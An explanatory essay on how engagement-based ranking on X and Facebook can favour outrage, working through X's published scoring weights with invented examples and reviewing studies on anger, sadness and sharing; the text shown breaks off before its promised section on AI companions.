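# Engagement-optimised social media ranking, outrage and despair, and what it teaches about AI companions

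## What is engagement-based ranking, and what counts as an intense emotion?

Engagement-based ranking orders the posts in a social media feed by how likely a particular user is to react to them. Engagement means any reaction the platform records, such as a like, a reply, a share, a click, or time spent looking at a post. Most large platforms, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), build their main feeds this way. Critics have long suspected that this method favours posts that carry or provoke strong negative emotion, especially outrage and perhaps also despair. Some now suspect the same of AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. Judging either suspicion requires some knowledge of how a feed is put together and more specific terms for emotions than "negative".

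### One post's route to a screen

Suppose a woman posts an angry complaint about her city's bus company at eight in the morning, and at noon a man across town who has never heard of her opens the app. X is the easiest platform for tracing what happens in between because it publishes code for its "For You" feed. The documentation X (2026) released with the May version of the code lists the stages in order.

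When the man opens the app, the system fetches his recent likes, replies and shares and the list of accounts he follows. It then gathers candidates, the posts that might go into his feed. Some come from a store of recent posts by accounts he follows. The woman's complaint is not among those, so it can only reach him through a search of everyone else's posts. For that search, a model turns each post into a long list of numbers, turns the man's history into another, and picks the posts whose numbers best match his. If he often reacts to posts about local transport, hers has a fair chance of being picked. Gathering candidates can be crude, but it has to be fast. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that this step cuts all of a platform's content to a few hundred posts,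 because running the full prediction on every post for every user would take far too long.

Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the man has already seen, posts by people he has blocked and posts containing words he has muted. What survives goes to the ranking model, which estimates the probability that he will take each of fifteen actions on each post. Will he like it, reply to it, repost it, follow its author? Will he dwell on it, that is, stop scrolling and look? The list includes hostile reactions too, such as muting or reporting the author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight set for that action and adds up the results:

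score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that is likely to provoke them ranks lower. The system then adjusts the scores, for instance by marking down repeated posts by one author so that nobody fills the whole feed. It sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. A last check removes deleted posts, spam and gore. If the complaint about the buses is still there, the man sees it, and the system records what he does next for use on his next visit.

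The scoring does not look for anger specifically. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from the system, and now relies on a model trained on past behaviour to determine relevance. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes such a model as predicting engagement roughly from how similar users engaged with similar posts. If angry complaints have drawn replies from people who resemble the man, the next angry complaint gets a higher predicted chance of a reply, even if no engineer intended this. The predictions are poor for one person on one occasion. By Narayanan's figures, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much better across millions of people, and a tilt towards some kind of content would matter at that scale.

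### The chronological feed, and why platforms left it

A chronological feed instead shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The man would see the complaint only if someone he follows reposted it. Twitter's feed worked more or less like this until 2016.

Recommendation systems began in shops. Amazon had one in the late 1990s and Netflix in 2000, but social media adopted them late. In 2010 Facebook used a formula called EdgeRank, which its engineers wrote by hand. It combined how close the user seemed to the poster, what type of item it was (photos counted for more than text) and how old it was, and the feed still ran roughly newest first. Machine learning later took over, and in 2018 Facebook introduced a score it called "meaningful social interactions", built from predictions of likes, comments, reshares and similar actions. Twitter and Instagram brought in ranked feeds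 in 2016. TikTok, which launched the same year, hardly relies on whom a user follows.

The platforms had a respectable reason for the change. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, so what they saw already depended on when they happened to open the app. The platforms also had a commercial reason. They earn money when people keep coming back and see advertisements, but they have no good way to measure how much one post contributes to someone returning next month. They can, however, tell within seconds whether that person liked the post. Narayanan therefore describes engagement as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for goals that are hard to measure, and adds that developers know its limits.

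Researchers usually still measure amplification against the chronological feed. Amplification is how much more of some content a ranked feed shows than a stated baseline would. If the chronological feed would have shown a user two angry posts in ten and the ranked feed shows three, the ranked feed has amplified angry posts by half. The choice of baseline matters because a chronological feed is not neutral. Accounts that post all day take up more of it, and it leaves out strangers' posts unless someone reposts them. A difference between the two feeds may therefore come as much from where the ranked feed drew its candidate posts as from how the model scored them.

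### Pleasantness, arousal and intensity

Psychologists commonly place emotions on two dimensions, following a model James Russell published in 1980. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, from misery to delight. Arousal is how activated a person is, from drowsy or calm to agitated or elated. Joy and relief are both pleasant, but joy is higher in arousal. Among unpleasant states, the review *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* classes anger and fear as high-arousal, and sadness, depression and fatigue as low-arousal.

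Here, outrage means anger at a perceived moral wrong, usually with a wish to blame or punish someone. Like other anger, it is unpleasant and high in arousal. Despair means intense sadness with hopelessness, including expressions of self-harm or suicidal feeling. It is harder to place on the scales of pleasantness and arousal. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) quotes standard ratings that put sadness at −0.896 for pleasantness and −0.424 for arousal, which makes it very unpleasant and moderately low in arousal. Despair itself appears at the unhappy end of a well-known pleasantness scale, which *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reprints with the wording "melancholic, despaired, or bored".

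Despair and boredom can both be low in arousal, but despair is more intense. In *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures*, Liang, van Hout and van Heuven (2026) define intensity as the overall strength of an emotion and arousal as the bodily activation that goes with it, and they note that an intense emotion can be high or low in arousal. Dutch and Korean listeners in their experiment rated high-arousal voices as more intense on average, though some emotions were exceptions.

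Sadness is often low in arousal, but the evidence doesn't support saying it always is. In *Emoji as Affective Symbols*, people rated faces, emoji and emoticons for arousal. The sad ones averaged 4.11, closer to the angry ones (4.72) than to the neutral ones (3.06). Despair mixed with panic is presumably higher in arousal than sadness.

Arousal matters for ranking because it seems to affect what people do with a post. The marketing researcher Jonah Berger, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do We Share Stories, News, and Information With Others?*, argues that angry people pass things on because they are "fired up", whereas sadness goes with inaction. If that is right, outrage produces plenty of replies and shares for a ranking model to learn from, but a despairing post might produce only a record that someone looked at it for a long time.

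How a feed treats despair may then depend on whether it counts the time people spend looking at a post. Narayanan raised this worry in general terms in a second piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, about the formula Twitter published in 2023. He was glad that the formula appeared to leave out viewing time, since people stare at things they would never choose to share. The list of predicted actions that X published in 2026 includes viewing time. Findings about anger therefore can't simply be applied to despair, though none of this shows that feeds amplify despair.

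### Four claims in one sentence

"Social media makes people angry" can mean at least four things: that posts express anger, that readers feel angry when they read them, that the ranking system shows more of these posts than a baseline would, or that readers are angrier people a month later. The post about the buses expresses anger, but it might make a fellow passenger furious, hurt a bus driver and amuse someone who cycles to work. Evidence for one of the four claims doesn't settle the others.

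Good studies measure the emotions a post expresses separately from those it makes readers feel. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected about ten tweets from each of the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users. They asked the users what emotions each tweet's author was expressing and what the tweet made them feel. This design measures expressed emotion, momentary felt emotion and amplification, but not lasting effects. Measuring lasting effects requires changing people's feeds and tracking them for weeks.

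Even expressed emotion is hard to measure. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that readers infer more outrage from a message than its author reports having felt, so a count of outraged posts depends partly on who labels them. Milli and colleagues guarded against this by also having a language model, GPT-4, label the tweets, and got broadly similar results.

### What people do and what they say they want

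Engagement-based ranking assumes that what people do shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference. The alternative is to ask them, which yields a stated preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with this assumption using a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or he may hope somebody will take the bowl away, even though he would eat any refill. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely guess that he wanted more.

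In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item in the feed has some probability *p* of capturing the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking about it. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still has something to gain from the session. A platform can lengthen sessions by raising *q*, which makes users better off, or by raising *p*, which makes them spend more time on things they did not want. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell which has happened. If *p* rises far enough, the reflective self decides that opening the app is not worthwhile, and a heavy user suddenly quits.

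Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed. Angry engagement is especially easy to misread. The Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both kinds of engagement as a request for more.

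Stated preferences also have weaknesses. People can give the answer that flatters them, and there are never enough answers. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their system on what people watched, rather than on survey answers or thumbs up, because they had orders of magnitude more viewing data. So when survey answers and behaviour disagree, the survey is not necessarily right.

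### Thermometers and standard deviations

Many experiments on feeds test whether ranking makes political opponents like each other less. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is the gap between someone's rating of their own political side and their rating of the other. A voter who rates her own party at 85 and the opposing one at 25 has a gap of 60 degrees. The gap can widen because she likes the other party less or her own party more, and it doesn't measure how far apart the two sides are on policy.

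Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. If people's ratings of the other party have an SD of 20 degrees, a change that lowers the average by 4 degrees is an effect of 0.2 SD. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. With bell-shaped data, a rise of 0.2 SD moves the average person from the 50th percentile of the old distribution to about the 58th. Most people would never notice a change this small, but it might matter across a whole electorate.

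Milli and colleagues divide each of their differences by the standard deviation (SD) of the same measure in the chronological feed. For anger in tweets, that SD describes how much judgements about the tweets vary. An experiment on affective polarisation would normally use the SD among people, so an effect of 0.2 SD in one study is not directly comparable to an effect of 0.2 SD in the other.

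## How does a ranking formula come to favour anger?

X's scoring formula includes a term for replies, and angry people reply a lot, so the formula can favour anger even though it has no term for it. It counts all replies the same, whether they say "congratulations" or "you should resign". How much this affects a feed depends partly on the weights, which X published in August 2026 and has adjusted since.

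### The weights

To score a post, the formula multiplies each action's predicted probability by its weight and adds the results. X released its working weights on 13 August 2026, together with the code that trains and runs its ranking model. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the weights. Social Media Today, a trade publication, gives matching values for the main actions, citing Business Insider. The weight for viewing time comes from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an account of an AI-assisted reading of the code.

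The 2023 column below shows what Twitter used when it first opened its code, as summarised by PostEverywhere, a software vendor.

| Action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | none listed |
| Quote, or share by direct message | none listed | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | none listed | 20 |
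| Follow the author | none listed | 4 |
| Each second of viewing | none listed | 0.004 |
| Block, "not interested", mute | −74 for negative feedback | −31.2, −43.2, −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 figures changed almost as soon as they were public. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, an early analysis from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, valued a reply at 27 reposts, twice the value in the table. Narayanan mentions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the file had already changed once since the release, which probably explains the difference.

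### Probabilities, not counts

When the August weights came out, readers wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. The claim spread quickly enough that X's engineers added a long comment to the code the next day explaining the mistake.

Each weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will react in a certain way, such as liking or reporting the post, if it appears in his feed. The number of likes or reports the post already has doesn't enter the sum. Other people's reactions matter only indirectly, because the model learns from them what viewers like him tend to do.

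X's engineers said they gave reports a huge negative weight because reports are so rare that they would otherwise never affect the ranking. According to Antipov, a viewer is on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. The report weight is 468 times the size of the like weight, so on those averages the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds (468 / 1,000 = 0.47).

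The same reasoning applies to replies, and it makes the formula look less perverse. JOPR points out that the weights allow for how common each action is, so weighting a reply at 5 and a like at 0.5 needn't mean that X considers a reply ten times as good. If replies are a tenth as common as likes, the two terms contribute equally to a typical post's score. Posts gain when they have unusually many predicted replies for their number of predicted likes. Twitter users have long said, disapprovingly, that the author of such a post got "ratioed".

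### A calm post and an infuriating one

Suppose the model scores two posts for the same viewer, a pleasant photograph of a restored tram and a claim that bus drivers are lazy and overpaid. The probabilities below are invented, the weights are those of August 2026, and the sums leave out viewing time and every other action. The last row applies X's bonus for posts by mutual follows, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when the viewer and the poster follow each other.

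| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.050 | 0.005 × 5 = 0.025 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Infuriating | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.020 | 0.03 × 5 = 0.150 | 0.0002 × −234 = −0.047 | 0.123 |
| Infuriating, with a higher chance of a report | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.001 × −234 = −0.234 | −0.064 |
| Calm, from a mutual follow | 0.050 | 0.005 × 20 = 0.100 | 0 | 0.150 |

The viewer is less than half as likely to like the remark about bus drivers as the tram post, yet the remark scores about 60% higher, entirely because of replies. But if the chance of a report rises above roughly 4 in 10,000, the infuriating post drops below the calm one, and at 10 in 10,000 its score is negative. Adding a chance of about 1 in 900 of a milder reaction, pressing "not interested", would bring the infuriating post in the second row level with the tram post.

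The formula therefore promotes posts whose anger produces replies and demotes those whose anger produces reports. This presumably favours provocation that breaks no rule. People can report a racial slur, but the natural response to a smug and unfair opinion about bus drivers is to argue with its author. Social Media Today, writing for brands that want more reach, concludes that divisive posts still get responses but are risky.

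Penalties for reports are also personal to each viewer, so they threaten a provocative post less than they might seem to. The post's score drops for viewers who are likely to report it, and for people who behave like them, but much less for someone who would rather argue. The formula can therefore show the post less to people who would complain about it and more to people who would fight with its author.

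After computing the sum, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. This would lower a stranger's remark about bus drivers from 0.123 to 0.092. The remark would still rank above the tram post, even if the tram post came from an account the viewer follows. According to JOPR, the system moves negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, so those posts still rank below all others. The system also reorders the results for variety.

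The weight on viewing time is only 0.004, but it multiplies seconds rather than a probability. If the model predicts that someone will look at a post for twenty seconds, the term adds 0.08, more than the calm post's entire score in the table. JOPR warns against treating such sums as an exchange rate, since a term's real contribution depends on the scale and spread of the model's predictions. Still, this term could raise the ranking of a post that people stare at without reacting, as they might with a despairing one.

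With the 2023 weights, the same invented probabilities give the calm post 0.118 and the infuriating one 0.351, a ratio of about three to one. With the August 2026 weights, the ratio was about 1.6 to one. The older formula also gave 75 points for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, whether the exchange was friendly or a quarrel. On weights alone, X's formula now favours anger that provokes replies less than Twitter's did. This doesn't establish whether the feed does too, because X has also replaced the model that supplies the probabilities.

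People who post for a living have learned this incentive from experience. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the blogger thezvi (2026) says that the few times he has gone viral, he was always at least slightly toxic and left readers room to tell him he was wrong. This is one man's recollection, and he may remember the events as fitting the theory better than they did.

### What X says it fixed in July 2026

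Rage bait is content made to gain attention by provoking anger. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, publicly agreed that the platform's ranking formula had been spreading it. He was responding to a study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, which found that replying is where people most often engage with posts at odds with their own values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes his answer: "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". He added that X had known angry replies led people to see more of the same.

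This is good evidence about the mechanism, because Bier had access to X's internal data and was conceding a fault in a product he had run. His claim that the problem was over deserves more caution. He said that X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts the month before, and that this had cut rage bait about tenfold.

The "15x" doesn't match the code. According to JOPR, X adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 when the post is by a mutual follow, which raises it to 20, or four times as much. The bonus applies only to original posts, not to replies or reposts. Perhaps Bier meant "plus fifteen". Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release of the code, also puts a reply between mutual follows at 20 points.

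Bier's account of the tweak's purpose also changed. When he announced it on 13 July, he called it small and said that data about mutual follows had been missing from the algorithm. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes him as saying that, as a result, the reply section felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". Five weeks later, he credited the same tweak with removing about nine-tenths of the rage bait.

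In the worked example, a bonus for friends doubles the score of the friend's calm post to 0.150, which lifts it above the stranger's infuriating one. The feed has room for only so many posts, so each friend's post that rises pushes something else down.

However, the bonus applies to the predicted chance of a reply, whatever the reply's tone. If the remark about bus drivers came from a mutual follow, it would score 0.573 with the same probabilities, far above anything in the table. The change works against rage bait only if friends provoke each other less than strangers do. That seems likely on the whole, though perhaps not in politically divided families.

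Bier's statement, as 404 Media quotes it, doesn't define rage bait or include any measurements, so the tenfold figure rests on his word. thezvi, who is outside X, informally checked how much his feed had changed by having an AI model go through it. By the model's count, accounts he follows made up 27% of the feed in April and 37% in July, after the tweak, so the share from everyone else fell from 73% to 63%, or by about a seventh.

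If rage bait came only from strangers and fell in proportion to their posts, that would be far less than a tenfold cut. Other users he quotes noticed a much bigger shift, and one put the share of posts from followed accounts at 90%. A cut close to tenfold is conceivable for someone who had previously seen mostly strangers' posts. But nobody counted rage bait in these checks, and X had changed other things between April and July.

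X has kept adjusting the formula since. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* describes a release from after 24 November 2026 in which the weight of a like is 0.708 and the weight of "not interested" has gone from −43.2 to −55.72. With these weights and everything else unchanged, the infuriating post still scores higher than the calm one, 0.132 to 0.096.

X also has a label for posts that look as if they are fishing for replies. According to X's description, which Mick quotes, predicted replies no longer count when it ranks such a post. Without its reply points, the infuriating post would score −0.018 and go to the bottom of the feed. Mick can't confirm that the rule is in use, because one switch is missing from the public code. It is also unclear how many infuriating posts the label would catch. A post that says "Tell me I'm wrong" is obviously fishing for replies, but an insulting opinion about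 bus drivers attracts them without any such request.

### Facebook's angry button

Facebook had faced this problem years earlier, with the advantage that some users showed their anger by clicking a button marked "angry". In 2016 it added five emoji reactions alongside the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its ranking system counted each reaction as five likes, Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* in October 2021, using internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. The reason was commercial, as posts that drew emoji reactions tended to keep people engaged.

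The "meaningful social interactions" score followed in January 2018. Its stated aim was to show people more posts that start conversations with friends and family, and fewer that they watch passively. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz published its point values in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned thirty. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

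The thirty points for a comment may well have mattered more than the more famous angry emoji. A long furious comment earned as many points as a long affectionate one, and six times as many as an angry face. Bier described the same ambiguity in X's reply predictor. Facebook's experience also gives some reason to doubt his remedy, because its formula took friendship into account from the start and its staff still found that it rewarded anger.

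One Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Other staff reported that the 2018 formula was having unhealthy effects on political and news content in particular, as publishers and political parties adapted to it.

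Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to four likes in 2018, along with the other emoji, and to zero in September 2020, when it set love and sad at two likes each. According to the leaked documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent material, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. If that is right, the extra weight on anger had done very little to keep users active. But the result comes from an internal test known only through those documents, so outsiders can't examine how Facebook ran it.

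Facebook said that it works to understand which content gives people bad experiences and shows less of it, including posts with an unusual share of angry reactions. Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive, told the *Journal* that people will find ways to exploit any system that optimises for something, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. The company also denied that a ranking change had caused political division, noting that division in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That doesn't answer most of its critics, who argued that the formula made division worse, not that it created it.

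A better objection is that Facebook never singled out anger. The formula gave all five emoji the same weight, so it is a misreading to say that anger counted five times as much as affection. People also clicked love far more often. The *Post* cites a 2020 document with weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. At five points each, the loves would have been worth about 55 billion points and the angry reactions about 2 billion.

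That objection refutes the slogan but only partly answers the staff's findings. A ranking system compares posts with one another, so the effect of angry reactions depends on which posts receive them, and the data scientists found them concentrated on the worst political and health content. A post that few people would love might get most of its score from angry faces, at five points each. Equal weights can still help such posts, and the 2020 change suggests that they did.

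Facebook could at least set the weight of the angry reaction to zero without interpreting any text. X has no angry button, so to separate hostile replies from friendly ones it has to read the text, look for signs of baiting, or, as it did in July, use friendship as a rough guide.

### What the weights leave out

Researchers have criticised each of X's releases, though less strongly each time. In 2023 CSMaP noted that the trained model's parameters and the data were missing. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers were little more impressed by the January 2026 release. The August release is far more substantial. X's Keith Coleman told TechCrunch, in an interview that appears in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, that outsiders can even run the ranker themselves.

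They can run such experiments, within limits. Antipov explains that X supplies synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for them. These let a programmer check that the system works as described, but synthetic data can't show what real users reply to. Some of X's settings also vary between experimental groups of users. Several Slashdot commenters asked how anyone outside the company could verify that the published code is the code X runs.

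The infuriating post won in the worked example because its chance of a reply was 0.03 and the calm post's was 0.005. X's trained model estimates these chances for each viewer from records of what millions of people have done, so they don't appear in the code. If both posts had the same chance of a reply, the August weights would put the calm post about the tram first.

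## Do angry posts really draw more engagement?

In the worked example, the infuriating post got six times as many replies, but that figure was invented. Whether real angry posts draw more replies depends on how people behave, which researchers were studying before Twitter or Instagram had ranked feeds.

In an early large test, *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman followed nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles over three months and recorded which ones made the newspaper's most e-mailed list. An article one standard deviation higher in anger was 34% more likely to make the list. The same increase in awe raised an article's chances by 30%, while the same increase in sadness lowered them by 16%. Positive articles also did better than negative ones overall, so negativity alone doesn't explain the sharing. Arousal fits the results better, since anger and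 awe both stir people up and sadness often doesn't.

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) studied the public sharing of 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used one dictionary of moral words and another of emotional words, and called words found in both, such as "hate", "moral-emotional". Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets on gun control, 17% more on same-sex marriage and 24% more on climate change. These increases compound, so at the average of 20%, a tweet that would otherwise get 100 retweets gets 120 with one such word and 144 with two.

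The moral-emotional words in this result include positive ones such as "compassion", so it doesn't prove that outrage spreads, though people often cite it that way. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, many of them celebratory, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with nearly twice as many retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. Anger was associated with more retweets on climate change and fewer on same-sex marriage. Sadness was the only emotion with a consistent pattern. It was associated with fewer retweets on all three topics, by 27% on average.

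Other studies also find that the topic matters. Schöne, Parkinson and Goldenberg (2021), in *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter*, found that negative tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, drew more retweets, while a positive tone made no difference. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found the reverse in tweets about COVID-19 research papers, where each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets and negative words had no clear effect.

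### Posts about the other side

Mentioning political opponents is associated with a much larger increase in shares than using emotional language. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden analysed 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021). They counted words that referred to each party, including the names of its politicians. For news outlets, each word about the opposing side was associated with 29% to 57% more shares, depending on the platform and the outlet's politics. For members of Congress, the range was 58% to 180%. Moral-emotional words were associated with increases of 5% to 17%.

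On Facebook, posts with more words about the opposing side also tended to get more comments, more laughing faces and many more angry faces. For liberal outlets, each such word more than tripled the expected number of angry reactions. The angry face was on average the most common emoji on news outlets' posts, although across Facebook people clicked "love" about 25 times as often as the angry face.

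But a post can name an opponent without attacking him. One of the most shared posts from liberal outlets, with 82,886 shares, just announced that President Trump had been impeached. Some of the effect may therefore reflect interest in big political news. That can't explain all of it, because posts naming one's own side are just as political, yet they helped news outlets less and were associated with fewer retweets for members of Congress.

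Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) measured hostility more directly in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to label 62,118 Facebook posts by American politicians, commentators and partisan outlets for hostility towards the other side and solidarity with their own. The posts date from July 2024, when a gunman shot Donald Trump and, eight days later, Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign. The table shows the extra engagement that went with each kind of post.

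| Period in July 2024 | Conservative accounts: hostility | Conservative accounts: solidarity | Liberal accounts: hostility | Liberal accounts: solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shooting | 43% | 36% | 47% | 20% |
| After the shooting | 20% | 53% | 55% | 3% (not significant) |
| After Biden's withdrawal | 51% | 26% | 79% | 91% |

Hostile posts usually drew the most engagement, but each party's supporters responded more to expressions of solidarity when their own leader was in trouble. A ranking model trained on these reactions would normally learn to favour hostility, though it might favour solidarity during such a crisis.

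### The letters X, Y and Z

All of these studies of social media posts are correlational, and Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, argued that such correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. They reproduced the 2017 result on its original data, then ran the same analysis on six other collections totalling 380,471 tweets. Moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets in two collections, about COVID-19 and the Mueller report on Russian interference, and with 9% fewer in tweets about #MeToo. The other three collections showed no clear relationship. When the researchers added the controls from the 2017 study, such as the tweet author's number of followers, the COVID-19 result disappeared but the Mueller result remained.

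They also invented a ridiculous theory, "XYZ contagion", to see whether it would pass the same test. It holds that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. A higher count of those letters predicted more retweets in four of the six collections. In five of the six, the letter count predicted retweets better than the count of moral-emotional words did on its own.

The letter Z is not a plausible cause of retweets. Longer tweets may get shared more and also contain more of every letter. In a collection of 100,000 tweets, even a faint, meaningless pattern like this can be statistically significant. Results can also depend on the analyst's many choices, such as which controls to include and whether to drop the few tweets with enormous retweet counts. Burton and colleagues ran up to 40 versions of the moral-emotional analysis on each of their three largest collections. Depending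 on the collection and the version, moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets, fewer, or no difference. The researchers accept that the effect may well exist, but argue that this kind of evidence can't establish it.

The original researchers responded with a bigger test, which they first circulated in 2021. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, registered their method in advance and applied it to 849,266 new messages. The topics, listed by Hendrix (2021) in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, included Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings, the death of George Floyd and the argument over masks. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more shares. The team also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12%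 (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%).

The replication is good evidence against the charge that the finding depends on one dataset or a convenient choice of model. The effect is smaller than the original 20%, but it is still there. It doesn't resolve the complaint about causes, since counting more tweets can't show that the words made people share them. Burton and colleagues had also pointed out that a plan registered in advance still commits the researcher to one defensible analysis out of many.

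Replacing the dictionaries with a language model changes the results considerably. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a work in progress from Oxford, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-nano to label the moral content in nine collections from the earlier dispute. Moral content was associated with significantly more retweets in seven of them, including #MeToo, where the dictionary method had given the opposite result. Cheng and colleagues report much larger effects than the dictionary studies did, but their comparison seems to mix moral-emotional words with purely moral ones, so the difference in size isn't reliable. The #MeToo reversal supports both sides of the dispute, because it suggests that crude word counts can hide a real effect and that the answer depends on how moral content is measured.

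Retweet counts have another weakness as evidence about ranking. X's formula uses the chance that someone who sees a post will react to it, but retweet counts also depend on how many people saw the post. Rathje and colleagues adjusted for each account's follower count, but they couldn't adjust for how widely the feed showed each post. The impeachment post dates from December 2019, when Facebook's formula still counted an angry reaction as four likes, so the feed may have helped create some of the popularity the study measured.

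### Clicks on headlines

Randomised trials that count reactions per view avoid both problems. Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait, used to show different visitors different headlines for the same story and keep the one that drew the most clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, in which visitors saw 53,699 headlines 205 million times. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, which would take the average rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

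Robertson and colleagues found that sad words attracted clicks but angry and fearful words did not, though they had predicted that all three would. A headline one standard deviation higher in sad words had 0.7% better odds of a click. Fearful words lowered the odds by 0.7%, and angry words had no detectable effect, although the trials could not rule out a tiny one. Moral words, which are supposed to drive retweets, reduced clicks. In an exploratory analysis, however, a score for outrage that combined two basic emotions was associated with more clicks.

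Sadness therefore did worse in e-mails and retweets but slightly better in clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is because people click in private but share in public. Someone may read about a dying child alone at night without wanting to pass the story on. Sharing an angry post shows friends whose side you are on, which may be much of the reason people do it.

These trials have limits too. Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, and a headline with a negative word probably differs from the alternatives in other ways. The site also marketed itself as a source of positive news, so its readers may not be typical. And a headline containing the word "heartbreaking" is very different from a post by someone in despair.

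### Hiding toxic posts

George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested the effect of hostile posts more directly, by hiding them, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (first circulated in 2022). Volunteers installed a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen group, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The people who saw less toxic material spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. What they wrote also became less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found signs that toxicity makes people curious, so they may want to look further without enjoying what they find.

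*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites this as causal evidence that toxic content gets more engagement, and it is better evidence for that than any count of retweets. But a post can be toxic without being angry, like a calm insult, or angry without being toxic, like a furious but polite complaint about the buses. Hiding posts could also reduce activity simply by leaving gaps in conversations, so a platform that demoted toxic posts and showed something else in their place might lose less engagement.

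In an exploratory analysis of posts on X, however, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*) found that hostile political posts drew slightly fewer reposts per view than other political posts (0.662% against 0.674%) and fewer likes (4.6% against 5.23%). Even among posts that stayed on screen for at least a second, participants left about 95% of the hostile ones unliked.

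### How both can be true

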